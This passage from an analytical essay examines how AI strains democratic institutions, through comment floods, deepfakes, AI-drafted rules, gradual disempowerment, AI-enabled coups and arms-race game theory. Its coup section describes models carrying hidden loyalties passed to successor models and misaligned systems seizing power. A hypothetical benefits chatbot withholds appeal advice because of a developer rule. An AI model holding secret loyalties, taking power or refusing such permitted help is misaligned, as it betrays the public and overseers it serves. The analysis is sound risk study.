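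The effort of writing to officials helped limit the number of letters they received and gave them a sign of how much each writer cared or knew. This filter was never fair, because it also kept out people who had little free time or found it hard to write formal English. AI can help those people take part, but it also lets an organised group produce thousands of letters for almost nothing.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman describes a similar filter on citizens' initiatives, in which voters propose a law and collect signatures to force a ballot on it. He argues that the need for lawyers used to restrict initiatives to well-organised groups, but AI now lets one motivated person draft a law. He fears a rush of ballots on proposals that people have barely debated. His main example is an imagined European campaign in 2029, which shows how this could happen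 but not how likely it is.

Suppose an agency can read 500 comments a week. If 400 citizens each send one comment, it can read them all. If a campaign then adds 4,000 AI-generated comments and officials choose at random which to read, the chance that a given citizen's comment is read that week falls from 100% to about 11%.

| Generated comments | Chance that officials read a given citizen's comment that week | Weeks needed to read everything |
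|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 11% | 8.8 |
| 40,000 | 1.2% | 81 |

Federal agencies have to consider every relevant point, so the main effect on them is delay. A city council that votes next Tuesday does not have nine weeks, so it will probably leave most of the letters unread.

If the 4,000 comments are copies of a few templates, software can group them, leaving the agency with little more than the original 400. But AI can word each comment differently. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that varied comments will strain the tools agencies use to group similar text, and that this could appeal to people who want to delay a rule.

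### Swamped agencies

Mass comment campaigns are older than generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received almost 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice-and-comment process* (2021), one college student generated 7.7 million of them with a computer program. Firms working for broadband companies submitted over 8 million more, often using the names of real people, living or dead.

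More recently, in June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most agenda items draw fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. CiviClick's chief executive later told the newspaper that AI had not written these letters, though he said other clients were using the company's AI tool.

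Agency insiders thought the emails had influenced the vote. But the consultant who ran the campaign said that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, and one board member said she based her vote on the cost to households. The margin was two votes, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that they were.

In 2026 the Department of Labor received more than 12,000 suspicious comments in favour of letting Americans put retirement savings into private equity and cryptocurrency. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* describes a Bloomberg investigation that found the comments all followed one of five templates. They arrived in nearly identical daily numbers for a week and then stopped. Two of the supposed supporters had died before the comments appeared. Reporters could spot the campaign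 because its organisers were careless, but an AI model could easily have varied the wording.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has already faced that problem. Its 2023 proposal on digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments online, and some commenters said they had used AI. GAO found that the IRS had no way to identify AI-written comments and no policy on them. Yet IRS officials said the volume had not substantially delayed the rule, because they had enough staff at the time. This is the clearest case of AI-written comments, and it did little damage. The Southern California case is more troubling, but it may not have involved AI-written text.

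People can also manipulate the number of comments without writing any. Until September 2026, the federal website for comments let people say how many others they represented, and added that number to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed change to research grants when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question less than two months after Marcum and Haddad published their test. The fix was easy and the agency could make it alone, but it suggests that institutions can adapt quickly once someone finds a specific weakness.

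### Faking is cheaper than checking

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for the general election. The calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chair. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) reports that the fake took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to produce, and that the calls reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people.

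The League of Women Voters says Kramer needed only 36 hours to create and send the fake Biden robocalls. If only 5,000 people had each spent five minutes checking whether the call was genuine, they would have spent more than 400 hours in total, and the authorities spent far longer. The FCC announced a $6 million fine in September 2024, according to *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (NHPR, 2025). A jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025, almost 17 months after the calls, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). The League also won a civil judgment against Kramer, who never appeared in court in that case.

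Biden won the primary easily, so the calls did not change the result. They were also misuse, since Kramer set out to deceive people. But faking a message takes less work than checking one, whatever anyone intends, and this affects officials as much as voters.

Agency staff in Southern California tried to check whether the emails about gas heaters came from the people named on them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that they contacted 172 of those people and received five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the names being false. People with a complaint may also have been more likely to reply. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three had forgotten sending a message, and the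 agency could not draw a conclusion.

### What could restore the channel

The right remedy depends on what an agency wants from comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that federal law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments but not the number. If one engineer explains why a proposed brake standard would fail in cold weather, a thousand copies of that comment add nothing. Anyone who wants to know how many people support a rule would get a better answer from a survey than from comments, because the people who write in are rarely typical of the public.

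**AI triage.** AI can sort comments by the arguments they make, even if the wording differs. In the earlier example, suppose a filter removes 95% of the 4,000 generated comments and, by mistake, 10% of the citizens' comments. The agency is left with 560, and the chance that a citizen's comment is read rises from 11% to about 80%. But the mistakes may affect some groups more than others. A filter that looks for signs of AI would tend to exclude people who used it to translate or improve their own words. IRS officials told GAO that they must consider any unique comment, even one written by AI, so an agency would do better to sort by content than by authorship.

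Sorting also works best when people still read the important comments themselves. *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson, 2026) quotes an agency employee who uses AI "to tell me this is where to look", not to find out what is there. An official who reads only the summary may miss an unusual objection that the model has merged with a more common one.

**Proof-of-personhood** systems let people show that they are real and have not already registered, ideally without revealing who they are. They might use government identity documents, a visit to an office, or a face or iris scan. Planning Magazine reports that the South Coast agency is considering requiring human verification. Such a rule would have stopped someone from submitting comments in dead people's names. But it could exclude people without documents or discourage those who fear retaliation, such as employees reporting on their own industry.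 It also cannot show who wrote a letter or whether the sender understands it, since a campaign can ask 4,000 real people to approve text that AI wrote.

**Citizen panels.** An agency can instead choose participants by lot. An interest group then gains nothing by sending more messages. If it has 1,000 supporters in a region of 10 million adults, it has about a 1% chance of getting one of them onto a panel of 100. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters approved a change in the direction the assembly had recommended. But panels are slow and expensive, and their members are easier to pressure than a whole population. They may also lack relevant experts, such as an engineer who knows about brakes, so an agency would still need open comments to collect information.

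**Structured deliberation.** David Altman proposes a compulsory delay, with moderated debates, after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. The delay gives opponents time to answer a sudden campaign, whether people or AI wrote its messages. It does less for a small agency that lacks the staff to hold the debates. AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine might reduce the staff needed, if organised groups could not manipulate them.

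None of these remedies makes an institution act on what it hears. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' climate convention "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them.

The American response is still early. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give each agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, began asking people about their experience of commenting. National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* notes that the Conference's request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI specifically.

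### Decisions that nobody can check

Agencies are also using AI to process comments, and at least one has begun to write rules with it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect the feelings they express.

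By early 2026 the same department was also planning to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation, reports that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department did not need "even a very good rule". He wanted to cut the time between an idea and a complete draft to 30 days.

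Drafting rules faster could be useful, since they often take years and people may die while a safety standard is delayed. But American courts can strike down a rule if the agency has not explained it reasonably. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, reports that officials expected AI to do 80% to 90% of the writing and people to monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". A campaign might generate comments with one model, and the agency might summarise them with a second and answer them with a third. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that an agency could meet the formal requirements this way and still defeat their purpose.

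Researchers generally cannot trace how a large model reached a particular conclusion, and the explanation it gives may be wrong. A civil servant's stated reasons are not always the real ones either. Judges deal with this partly by testing whether the written reasons fit the evidence, and they can apply the same test to a rule that AI drafted. A judge can also sometimes order an official to testify about how a decision was made, but this would help little if the official had only proofread the AI's draft.

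An agency can check some of a model's work without understanding how it operates. If officials read a random sample of 400 comments and compare their judgements with the model's, they can estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points. This works well for routine sorting. But if one comment in 10,000 points out a fatal flaw in the rule, there is only a 4% chance that the sample includes it. The agency might count supporters and opponents accurately and still miss the flaw.

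The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made people disprove a computer's conclusion that they had received too much in benefits. It took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. The government then demanded repayment of the supposed overpayment unless the person could prove the calculation wrong, often with payslips from years earlier.

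*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the system kept complaints from ministers, and that human clerks would have collapsed under those complaints much sooner. The first claim is doubtful. Government lawyers had questioned the method in 2014 and the national ombudsman investigated it in 2017, so people knew about the problem, but the scheme continued until the government conceded in court in 2019 that such debts were not valid. The second claim is more plausible, because automation let the government issue far more demands than its staff could have checked by hand. The calculation was simple enough for lawyers to find the error. If a language model had weighed hundreds of details in each file, claimants might have found it much harder to show what had gone wrong.

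*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues more broadly that AI is taking the basic functions of all states out of legal and public control. The cases so far do not support a claim that general. Australian courts and a public inquiry eventually dealt with Robodebt, and American courts can still reject a badly reasoned rule. But the cases do show that review can come years after the harm.

### Developers' values in public services

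A government that uses a commercial model takes on some of the developer's judgements. Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot to answer claimants, and its developer has trained it to avoid giving legal advice. A woman asks whether she can appeal against a decision, and the chatbot tells her to consult a lawyer. No official chose that policy, and perhaps none knows about it. The developer's rule protects ordinary users from bad advice, but in a benefits office it could stop people from using a right the legislature gave them.

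Human staff also bring values to their work, but 1,000 benefits officers have different views, so a claimant who gets poor advice from one may get better advice from another. A model gives much the same answer in every office, and an update from its developer may change that answer everywhere overnight.

Governments can reduce this problem themselves by testing models on their own cases before buying them, requiring notice of changes, publishing the instructions they give a model, and keeping the ability to switch suppliers. Smaller governments have less bargaining power, and a town that buys the same chatbot as everyone else is unlikely to get its own version.

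More government control does not necessarily make a model more democratic, however. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". An elected president has a better claim than a company to decide how public services work. But the president's party also competes for votes, and a model that followed the party's view of neutrality could give the party an advantage in offices that are supposed to serve everyone. Public rules that a legislature has debated and courts can enforce would protect citizens better than the private choices of a developer or a president.

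### If states need their citizens less

Elections are only one reason governments pay attention to people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting, from the influence people have because institutions cannot work without them. Governments need people to keep the economy running, pay taxes, and carry out decisions as soldiers, police officers and clerks. If enough people strike, refuse to pay or refuse to serve, a government has to respond.

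AI could weaken this influence by taking over people's work. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on labour, a year-long strike by a tenth of workers would cost it about 8% of its revenue. If AI did most of the work and taxes on labour made up only 10% of revenue, the same strike would cost it 1%. The government could wait for the strikers to give up and use AI to do their jobs in the meantime.

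Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition between companies and between states to keep this process going. Money and political influence would then pass to those who own the AI.

States that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, says that because Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman do not depend on their citizens' labour, most of those citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to provide free health care and many public jobs, though they have given their citizens little say in government. If the comparison holds, people whose labour nobody needs may not starve, but they may depend on their rulers' generosity.

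Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross (2001) compared countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are strong before the money arrives may therefore survive it, which is a reason to strengthen them before AI replaces much human work.

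Some critics think voting will be enough to keep governments answerable to citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The treatment of pensioners supports this view. Most no longer work, but democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and they would benefit if those workers resisted a government that cancelled elections. A society in which hardly anyone's work mattered would not have that protection, and nobody has yet observed such a society.

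Other critics suggest that people could keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, or that governments could tax AI and distribute the money. *Position* recommends adopting such a tax before governments lose their reason to do so. Either measure would protect incomes, but only if the government continues to respect property and pay what it has promised. A tax on AI might even make the state more like an oil-producing state, because its revenue would come from a few companies instead of millions of workers.

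*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of understanding two more familiar dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power in a few people. If AI does what its owners want, some people are still in control, so it is too broad to say, as some versions of the argument do, that "humanity" loses power. For a citizen who has lost all influence, though, it may matter little that a few executives or officials are still in control.

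*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who are losing their jobs can still vote for limits on AI, go on strike or block the construction of data centres. Timing matters because a strike is most effective while employers still need the strikers. American workers still had this leverage in the spring of 2026, when unemployment was still low.

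### When nobody can refuse an order

A gradual loss of influence could also make a sudden seizure of power easier. Someone who wants to overthrow a government or stay in office illegally usually needs help from many people, and some of them may refuse. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it gave credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders only passively.

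Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse. If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 13%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, that chance would rise to 82%. Real conspirators don't act independently. One officer's refusal may encourage others to refuse, which makes human participants an even better safeguard.

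Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only that person. An AI developer might build secret loyalties into a model, so that it seems to serve everyone but helps one person when told to. That model might then pass the same loyalties on to models it helps design. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and weapons design.

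Using AI to stage a coup is misuse, but the opportunity to do so could arise from ordinary decisions. An army might replace soldiers with machines to save money and lives, and a ministry might replace clerks to save time. Without planning a coup, both would be removing people who could prevent one by refusing to cooperate.

The argument is still a forecast. No one has used AI in this way to seize a state, and armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. Taking over a country requires someone to guard buildings, arrest opponents and keep electricity and food supplies running. Robots able to do all this would take years to build, and legislators and journalists would notice them. A leader who already controlled a heavily automated army would face fewer of these obstacles than a group of AI executives.

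AI might also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. Soldiers often obey because they fear punishment for themselves or their families, a pressure that doesn't apply to a model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments and companies to make AI systems follow the law, test them for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable models among several independent bodies. But someone must decide what counts as an illegal order during a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts may disagree. Whoever trains the model would strongly influence that decision.

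A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argues that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because the plotters could not use other people to control the AI. This risk should deter anyone who understands it, but a president who expects prison after losing an election may accept it. Legislatures could make such a coup harder by requiring human crews and commanders in the units that guard the capital, even where machines would be cheaper.

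## Do weaker collective decisions make other dangers worse?

A legislature can require human crews in the units that guard the capital only if it notices the danger and can agree on a law. Most safeguards, including those against nuclear war, pandemics and AI accidents, also depend on noticing a danger and agreeing on a response. If AI makes governments and voters worse at deciding together, it could therefore raise the chance of disasters that have little to do with elections or public comments. Some writers use the word "multipliers" for harms that make other dangers worse. Drollette (2026) applies it to disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose, in *Introduction*, the opening piece of an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Yang and colleagues suggest that humanity's ability to deal with risks, whether or not they come from AI, may depend on how well its institutions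 can keep track of what is true.

### Kilian's three classes

Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) divides structural risks into three classes by where they start. He adapted two from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* and added the third, feedback loops, because he thinks they can turn a manageable problem into a lasting one.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Structural causes that precede AI | Software developers have long published their code. One who does this with a powerful model may release a fault that nobody has found, and cannot recall it. |
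| Causes that begin with AI systems | Software that finds hidden missiles makes their owner fear a first strike, whatever its makers intended. |
| Loops in which each worsens the other | American distrust of China led to limits on chip exports. These pushed China to build its own chip industry, which intensified the race. |

Kilian admits that sorting risks this way is a chicken-and-egg problem. The story about chips could start with Chinese policy, American fear or the promise of the technology, and each starting point would put it in a different class. The classes are more useful as a list of places to look for causes than as a way to sort risks.

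His examples explain how harm could spread, but rarely how much has occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly requires separate evidence for each step in a causal chain. Three chains are specific enough to check this way: from false content to war, from competition to accidents, and from damaged institutions to weak regulation of AI.

### False content in a military crisis

False content can make a war worse only if it reaches people with influence, they believe it, and their belief changes what a government does. There is good evidence that such content spreads and some evidence that leaders believe it, but very little that it has changed a decision to use force.

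On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched strikes across the border on 7 May. The two nuclear-armed countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May.

*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) draws on 1,200 social media posts about the conflict. Old or unrelated footage was the most common falsehood on both sides, and some posts passed off video game footage as combat. AI-generated content was a newer addition. One AI image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi drew 9.6 million views on X. Only 73 of the 437 X posts the researchers examined carried a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate.

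Some journalists and officials repeated falsehoods. Indian news outlets published reports based on a deepfake in which a Pakistani general seemed to admit losing two fighter jets, and at least two outlets later removed their stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. AI was not involved in another case, in which an Indian minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared a real photograph of a 2023 naval drill as proof of an attack on Karachi. The Indian navy later said it had never attacked the city, South Asian Voices reports.

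On 15 May, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate about a forged newspaper front page that called the country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies" (Alt News' *Pak deputy PM leads nation in praising Air Force*). Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says the page may be AI-generated. Dar spoke five days after the ceasefire, so his mistake could not have affected the fighting.

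Khan and colleagues conclude that online falsehoods fed the escalation, but they studied posts, not government decisions. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, comes closer to those decisions by interviewing 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. She found that perceptions drove the escalation more than objective conditions did. This gives little support to the multiplier claim, because the perceptions she describes did not depend on fakes. India saw the Pahalgam attack as terrorism backed by Pakistan, while Pakistan saw it as a pretext that India had staged. Both believed they could fight a limited conventional battle without starting a nuclear war, and neither saw much reason to use nuclear weapons first. American diplomacy and a hotline between the two armies helped to end the crisis.

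False reports of victory may even have made the ceasefire easier. McClafferty lists face-saving stories among what allowed both governments to stop, and people who think their side has won are more likely to accept a truce. The harm may come later, because each country could enter the next crisis with a mistaken idea of how the last one went. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that false information still clouded accounts of the fighting.

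AI-generated content was more prominent in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The New York Times identified more than 110 AI fakes in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that 7% to 8% of Community Notes on X mentioned AI, up from 1.5% around the 2024 American election. A mention of AI does not prove that anyone used it, and some notes may have concerned automated accounts because the search terms included "bot". Most disputed posts had no apparent connection with AI.

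In mid-March President Trump said he had seen a video of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire and had called his generals, who told him it was fake (Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (2026)). PolitiFact reported that US Central Command had already denied on 1 March that Iran had hit the ship, and that a post claiming Iran had sunk it had 8 million views by the next day.

This is the clearest case of fabricated footage misleading the leader of a nuclear power during a war. It is also evidence that ordinary checks work, since a phone call corrected the mistake. But this footage was easy to check because the generals could contact the ship. It would be much harder to check whether a rival was about to launch missiles, and a warning of an attack might leave too little time to try.

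Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. On 15 March Trump said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, but Reuters had verified footage of explosive-laden Iranian boats attacking two fuel tankers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026). Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. It is unclear whether Trump believed what he said, but fakes give leaders who want to ignore bad news a more plausible excuse.

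Governments add to the confusion when they use the same tools. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a video on Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account in which he used AI-generated Farsi, a language he does not speak, to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. Meanwhile, X's chatbot, Grok, labelled videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about where he was.

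The evidence that false beliefs can increase support for fighting comes mainly from experiments. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* (2025) reports that participants readily believed leaders who claimed self-defence, whether or not the claim was true, and supported their cause more. Followers then gave up more of their own resources to fight groups that posed no threat. A leader can make such a claim in an ordinary speech, so it is uncertain how much AI would add.

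The nuclear version of the argument rests on weaker evidence. Drollette introduces three scenarios by the analyst Herb Lin in which AI fakes help cause nuclear escalation, but all three are hypothetical. Drollette's real example is Russia's false claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was planning to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues that President Putin wanted to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance. Western governments rejected the claim, and international inspectors who visited three Ukrainian sites found no sign of such work. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Here too, the danger depended heavily on whether institutions could check a claim and convince others of the result.

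### Competition and accidents

The Uber crash gave some evidence that competition makes developers less careful, as did the game in which players who fell behind took more risks. Neither fully explains how a company with safety staff and written procedures could gradually become unsafe without noticing.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan suggested an answer after studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and managers and engineers came to accept the damage as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the shuttle programme would still have had about a 38% chance of safely completing the 24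 missions before Challenger's last.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies could drift in a similar way. It compares three technological disasters and concludes that an organisation can complete every safety process and still move towards failure, because the drift happens within those processes. For example, a team might relax its limit for a worrying test result each time it releases a model that exceeds the limit and nothing goes wrong. This is plausible, but a study of three disasters cannot show how many organisations had the same habits and avoided disaster.

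Competition can also change who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have set weaker standards of their own instead, and justify them by pointing to an arms race with China.

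Khlaaf and Myers West's history also suggests that competition need not lower safety standards, because the United States developed its nuclear safety standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They show how rivalry can be used to argue for lower standards, but they do not measure whether lower standards have led to more accidents.

### Can a weakened government still regulate AI?

AI would be harder to regulate if agencies were swamped and officials depended on the AI systems they were meant to check, and legislators who could not agree on the facts might never act. Kilian adds that oversight bodies often lack technical expertise, respond slowly and have overlapping responsibilities, and that journalists often cannot examine military AI. If AI worsened these weaknesses and poor oversight then let AI spread further, this would be one of the feedback loops Kilian describes.

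This chain has the least evidence. The IRS handled AI-written comments without substantial delay. Many regulators were slow and lacked expertise long before AI. A decision against regulation, such as Trump's refusal to slow AI development, does not show that a government is unable to regulate.

Climate policy is a partial precedent. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* reports that fossil fuel companies and some governments spread doubt to delay action, and that the UN's climate science panel warned in 2022 that misinformation was eroding support for cutting emissions. This is reasonable evidence that false beliefs can delay a safeguard. But the doubt did not come from AI, and countries also had a reason to wait because of the collective action problem.

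### What a delay could cost

A simple calculation shows why delay could matter even if weak institutions do not cause any disaster directly. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster each year until a government adopts a safeguard that removes the danger completely. If it takes *n* years, the chance of at least one disaster before then is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the total risk is about 2% over two years and about 10% over ten. If damage to institutions caused the extra eight years of delay, it would make a disaster nearly five times as likely. If competition also led developers to cut testing, and this doubled the yearly chance to 2%, the risk over ten years would be about 18%. Two harms that each seemed moderate would together raise the risk about ninefold.

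These numbers are only illustrative, and acting sooner is not always better. The next table keeps the yearly chance at 1% and compares safeguards of different quality.

| Safeguard | Chance of a disaster within ten years |
|---|---|
| Removes the danger after 2 years | 2.0% |
| Halves it after 2 years and removes it after 4 | 3.0% |
| Removes it after 4 years | 3.9% |
| Halves it after 2 years, with no later improvement | 5.8% |
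| None | 9.6% |

A legislature that takes two more years to make a half-effective rule fully effective does better than one that passes the weaker rule and stops. Passing the weaker rule first and then improving it is better still. Slow debate is therefore poor evidence that an institution is damaged, and failure to correct a weak rule is a more worrying sign.

### Alarm, recovery and the problem of measurement

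The calculation also assumes that danger does not affect the length of the delay, but a frightening event can shorten it. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended in October 1962. By the following August, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct communications link and to ban most nuclear tests.

One of Kilian's own examples supports the same conclusion. He cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones Industrial Average down about a thousand points within minutes, as a warning that failures can spread through connected systems. But the market recovered most of the loss that afternoon, and within five weeks regulators had approved automatic trading pauses for large stocks whose prices moved too fast.

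Recoveries like this are easier when everyone can see the shock and agree that it happened. Share prices were public, and both superpowers knew how close they had come to war. A gradual loss of expertise causes no such alarm, and even after an accident, people may not act if many of them think the evidence is fake. Some disasters could also be too large for institutions to learn from.

The multiplier claim can also be made to fit any outcome. Someone defending it can blame a government's slow response on damaged institutions, or explain a quick one by saying that alarm overcame the damage. Kilian concedes that measuring structural risk will likely be "difficult and imprecise". He proposes an index that would combine the spread of AI, its use by companies and armed forces, the state of AI policy, and people's dependence on the technology. The index is designed to measure the forces behind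 risks, not the risks themselves. Much of it would rise whenever people used more AI, even if their decisions got no worse, so it could support the multiplier claim only if it predicted something separate, such as accidents.

Researchers could test the claim more fairly by stating in advance what would count against it. For military crises, they would need records of what leaders saw and when. The argument about disinformation would look weak if several crises full of AI fakes escalated no further than similar earlier ones, and the records showed that leaders acted on information their staff had verified. The argument about competition would also be weaker if AI companies in close races had no more serious incidents, for the same amount of use, than companies with a comfortable lead.

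For regulation, the most useful measure may be the time between a public warning from experts and a working safeguard. Researchers could compare countries where agencies had lost expertise and trust in the news had fallen with similar countries where neither had happened. They would need to exclude governments that openly opposed regulation. If the countries with damaged institutions adopted safeguards just as quickly, and the safeguards were no weaker, there would be much less reason to believe that such damage makes other dangers worse.

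## When is one actor's restraint not enough?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that many significant risks from AI "cannot be addressed through unilateral action". Whether they were right depends largely on what an actor loses by holding back when its rivals do not, and on whether it can reduce that loss alone. The counterfactual test cannot settle the question.

### Two games between rivals

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each number is the value of an outcome to the country making the choice.

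| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a country one point more than holding back, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

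An agreement in this situation needs to be enforced with a penalty for racing, and the expected penalty has to be more than one point. If inspectors had only a 50% chance of catching a country that raced, the penalty would have to be more than two points.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because a lead brings less power than its advocates expect, or because hastily built AI endangers its owner. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is the better choice when

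3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means *p* > 2/3. This game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each may leave to catch a hare alone. Each country now wants to restrain if the other does. They may still end up racing out of fear. A country that gives its rival an even chance of holding back expects 2 from restraint and 2.25 from racing.

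In a stag hunt, the countries need assurance, or good evidence that the other side is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish verification, which tells each party whether the others are complying, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. Verification could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if someone punishes the violations it reveals.

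People who disagree about racing often disagree about which game the countries are playing. Someone who expects a lead to bring lasting dominance sees a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who doubts this may see a stag hunt. The two countries may also disagree about the game. If one believes the prize for racing alone is worth 4, it will race. A rival that expects this will race too, even if it believes the prize is worth only 2.5.

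Repetition can make restraint easier. Suppose the countries face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each would respond to any racing by racing in every later round. A country that raced first would gain one point once and lose one point in each later round, so it would do better by holding back if it expected more than one further round. But a country that expected its lead to end the contest for good would have no reason to fear retaliation.

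### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies. The authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly when its competitors might not:

- **High trust.** It expects the others to be careful too.
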